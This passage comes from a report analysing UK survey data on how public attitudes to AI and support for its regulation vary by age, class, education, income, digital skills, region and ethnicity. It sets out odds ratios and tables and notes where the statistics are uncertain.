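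Young people are optimistic about AI, but they worry about its effect on work at least as much as the public as a whole. In the King's survey, 69% of people aged 16 to 29 were worried about the economic impact of job losses, the same as among the whole public. Slightly more of them expected AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (28%, against 22% of the public). Among workers, 44% of that age group thought they would probably have to retrain for another career because of AI, compared with 16% of those aged 45 to 64. Younger workers have more of their working lives ahead of them, so they could be more worried about their careers without being more pessimistic about AI itself.

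### Class, income and education

British pollsters usually measure class by occupation. The ABC1 grades cover households where the main earner has a professional, managerial or clerical job, and the C2DE grades cover manual workers and people who depend on the state for their income. In the tracker, 77% of people in ABC1 households could explain AI at least partly, compared with 63% in C2DE households.

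Class is only weakly related to optimism about AI once other characteristics are held constant. DSIT found that the odds of expecting a positive effect on society were 0.82 times as high for C2DE respondents as for ABC1 respondents. If half of ABC1 respondents were positive, about 45% of otherwise similar C2DE respondents would be. DSIT writes that class also affected whether people expected to benefit personally, but the model it published for that question doesn't include class. DSIT dropped characteristics that made no significant difference, so class presumably made none after accounting for education and the other characteristics.

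Education matters more. Non-graduates' odds of expecting AI to benefit them personally were 0.65 times those of graduates, and their odds of expecting it to benefit society were 0.72 times those of graduates. The true differences may be larger, because DSIT's models also controlled for whether people could explain AI. University probably helps people understand AI, and understanding it may make them more hopeful, so controlling for understanding would remove some of the effect of education.

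Graduates are more worried about their own jobs, however. King's College London counted anyone with a higher education qualification as a graduate and found the following among workers:

| Workers who … | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| are excited that AI may make their job easier or more interesting | 41% | 28% |
| are worried that AI will replace their job | 45% | 34% |
| think AI can do at least some of their work as well as they can | 49% | 33% |
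| think they will probably have to retrain because of AI | 36% | 24% |

All four gaps are statistically significant. They suggest that graduates are both more hopeful and more fearful about AI because it can already do more of their work. A builder who thinks AI can't do his job has little reason to be excited or worried about it.

People on low incomes see less net benefit in AI, and political values don't explain the difference. When Sippy and colleagues controlled for politics as well as education and the other characteristics, people with household incomes above £1,500 a month still had higher scores for all eight uses. The gap was largest for welfare eligibility (0.35 points), the use that people on low incomes are most likely to face.

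People with basic digital skills viewed robotic care assistants, facial recognition and LLMs more favourably than people without them, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their views on AI for welfare eligibility or mental health chatbots. Teaching digital skills might therefore increase support for only some uses of AI. The tracker's results for digitally excluded people are not adjusted for other factors, so they can't show whether these people expect personal harm from AI because of digital exclusion itself or because of age and poverty.

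Optimism about AI also varied by region. With the same characteristics held constant, the odds of expecting AI to have a positive effect on society were 0.52 times as high in Scotland as in London, 0.56 in Northern Ireland and 0.62 in Wales. DSIT thinks London's technology industry may be the reason. But people in the north-east of England, which has no comparable industry, were as optimistic as Londoners. Only 201 of them took part, so their true odds could be anywhere from about 30% lower than Londoners' to 60% higher.

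### Ethnicity

Black and Asian people are more hopeful than white people about AI in general, though they are more concerned about police facial recognition. In DSIT's models, Black respondents' odds of expecting AI to have a positive effect on society were 1.87 times those of white respondents, and Asian respondents' odds were 1.52 times as high. The models allowed for ethnic minorities being younger on average. In the same survey, 64% of Black respondents expected AI to be good for healthcare, 12 points more than among all adults.

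The tracker interviewed only 189 Black people online, so the true ratio for society could be anywhere between 1.28 and 2.79. It is therefore fairly certain that Black people are more optimistic, but not how much more. Black respondents in the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes' random sample also saw significantly more net benefit in LLMs and mental health chatbots, which gives the finding some support.

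Black and Asian people's greater concern about facial recognition also remained after controlling for politics, income and education. Sippy and colleagues link this concern to evidence that facial recognition systems work less well for minorities.

### Who wants regulation?

Across age groups, greater use of AI and higher expectations of it partly correspond to less demand for regulation, but this isn't the case across levels of income, education or digital skills. Sippy and colleagues modelled who chose laws, or approval by a government regulator, as something that would make them more comfortable with AI. The table converts their results into odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that a group was more likely to choose the option than its comparison group.

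| Characteristic | Laws and regulations | Approval by a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over, compared with 18 to 34 | 1.54 | 1.35 |
| Household income above £1,500 a month, compared with below | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| Basic digital skills, compared with none | 1.72 | 1.36 |
| Degree, compared with no degree | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| One unit further right | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One unit more authoritarian | 0.81 | 1.01 (not significant) |

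Poorer people see more danger in AI, but people on higher incomes, who see more benefit in every use of it, are more likely to favour new laws. A campaign that presented regulation as something for people who fear AI would miss many supporters of regulation.

These results could understate how interested people with few digital skills are in regulation. The question let people choose as many measures as they liked, and someone who finds long online questionnaires difficult may choose fewer measures overall. Sippy and colleagues didn't publish a check on this, such as how many options each group chose in total.

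The age difference is the best supported, because it also appears when people have to choose between two options. King's College London found that 57% of people aged 16 to 29 wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed innovation, while 22% wanted the companies to be free to move fast. Among the public as a whole, the figures were 66% and 13%. In both groups 21% didn't know, so the gap isn't due to young people being less likely to have an opinion.

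When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked who should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely, people under 45 tended to favour the companies that develop it, while those over 55 preferred regulators. The Institute attributes this to differences in trust. Some younger people may therefore want just as much safety as older people, but want companies to be responsible for it. A law that made companies liable for harm might appeal to them more than a new regulator would, though the survey didn't test this.

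Women are more pessimistic about AI than men, but it is less clear whether they want more regulation. Sippy and colleagues did not include sex in their models, and King's did not report men's and women's answers separately for its question on close regulation. Ethnicity made no significant difference to support for laws or a regulator, but the survey had few Black respondents. Its results are consistent with a Black person's odds of choosing laws being anywhere from just over half those of someone who is neither Black nor Asian to about 70% higher.
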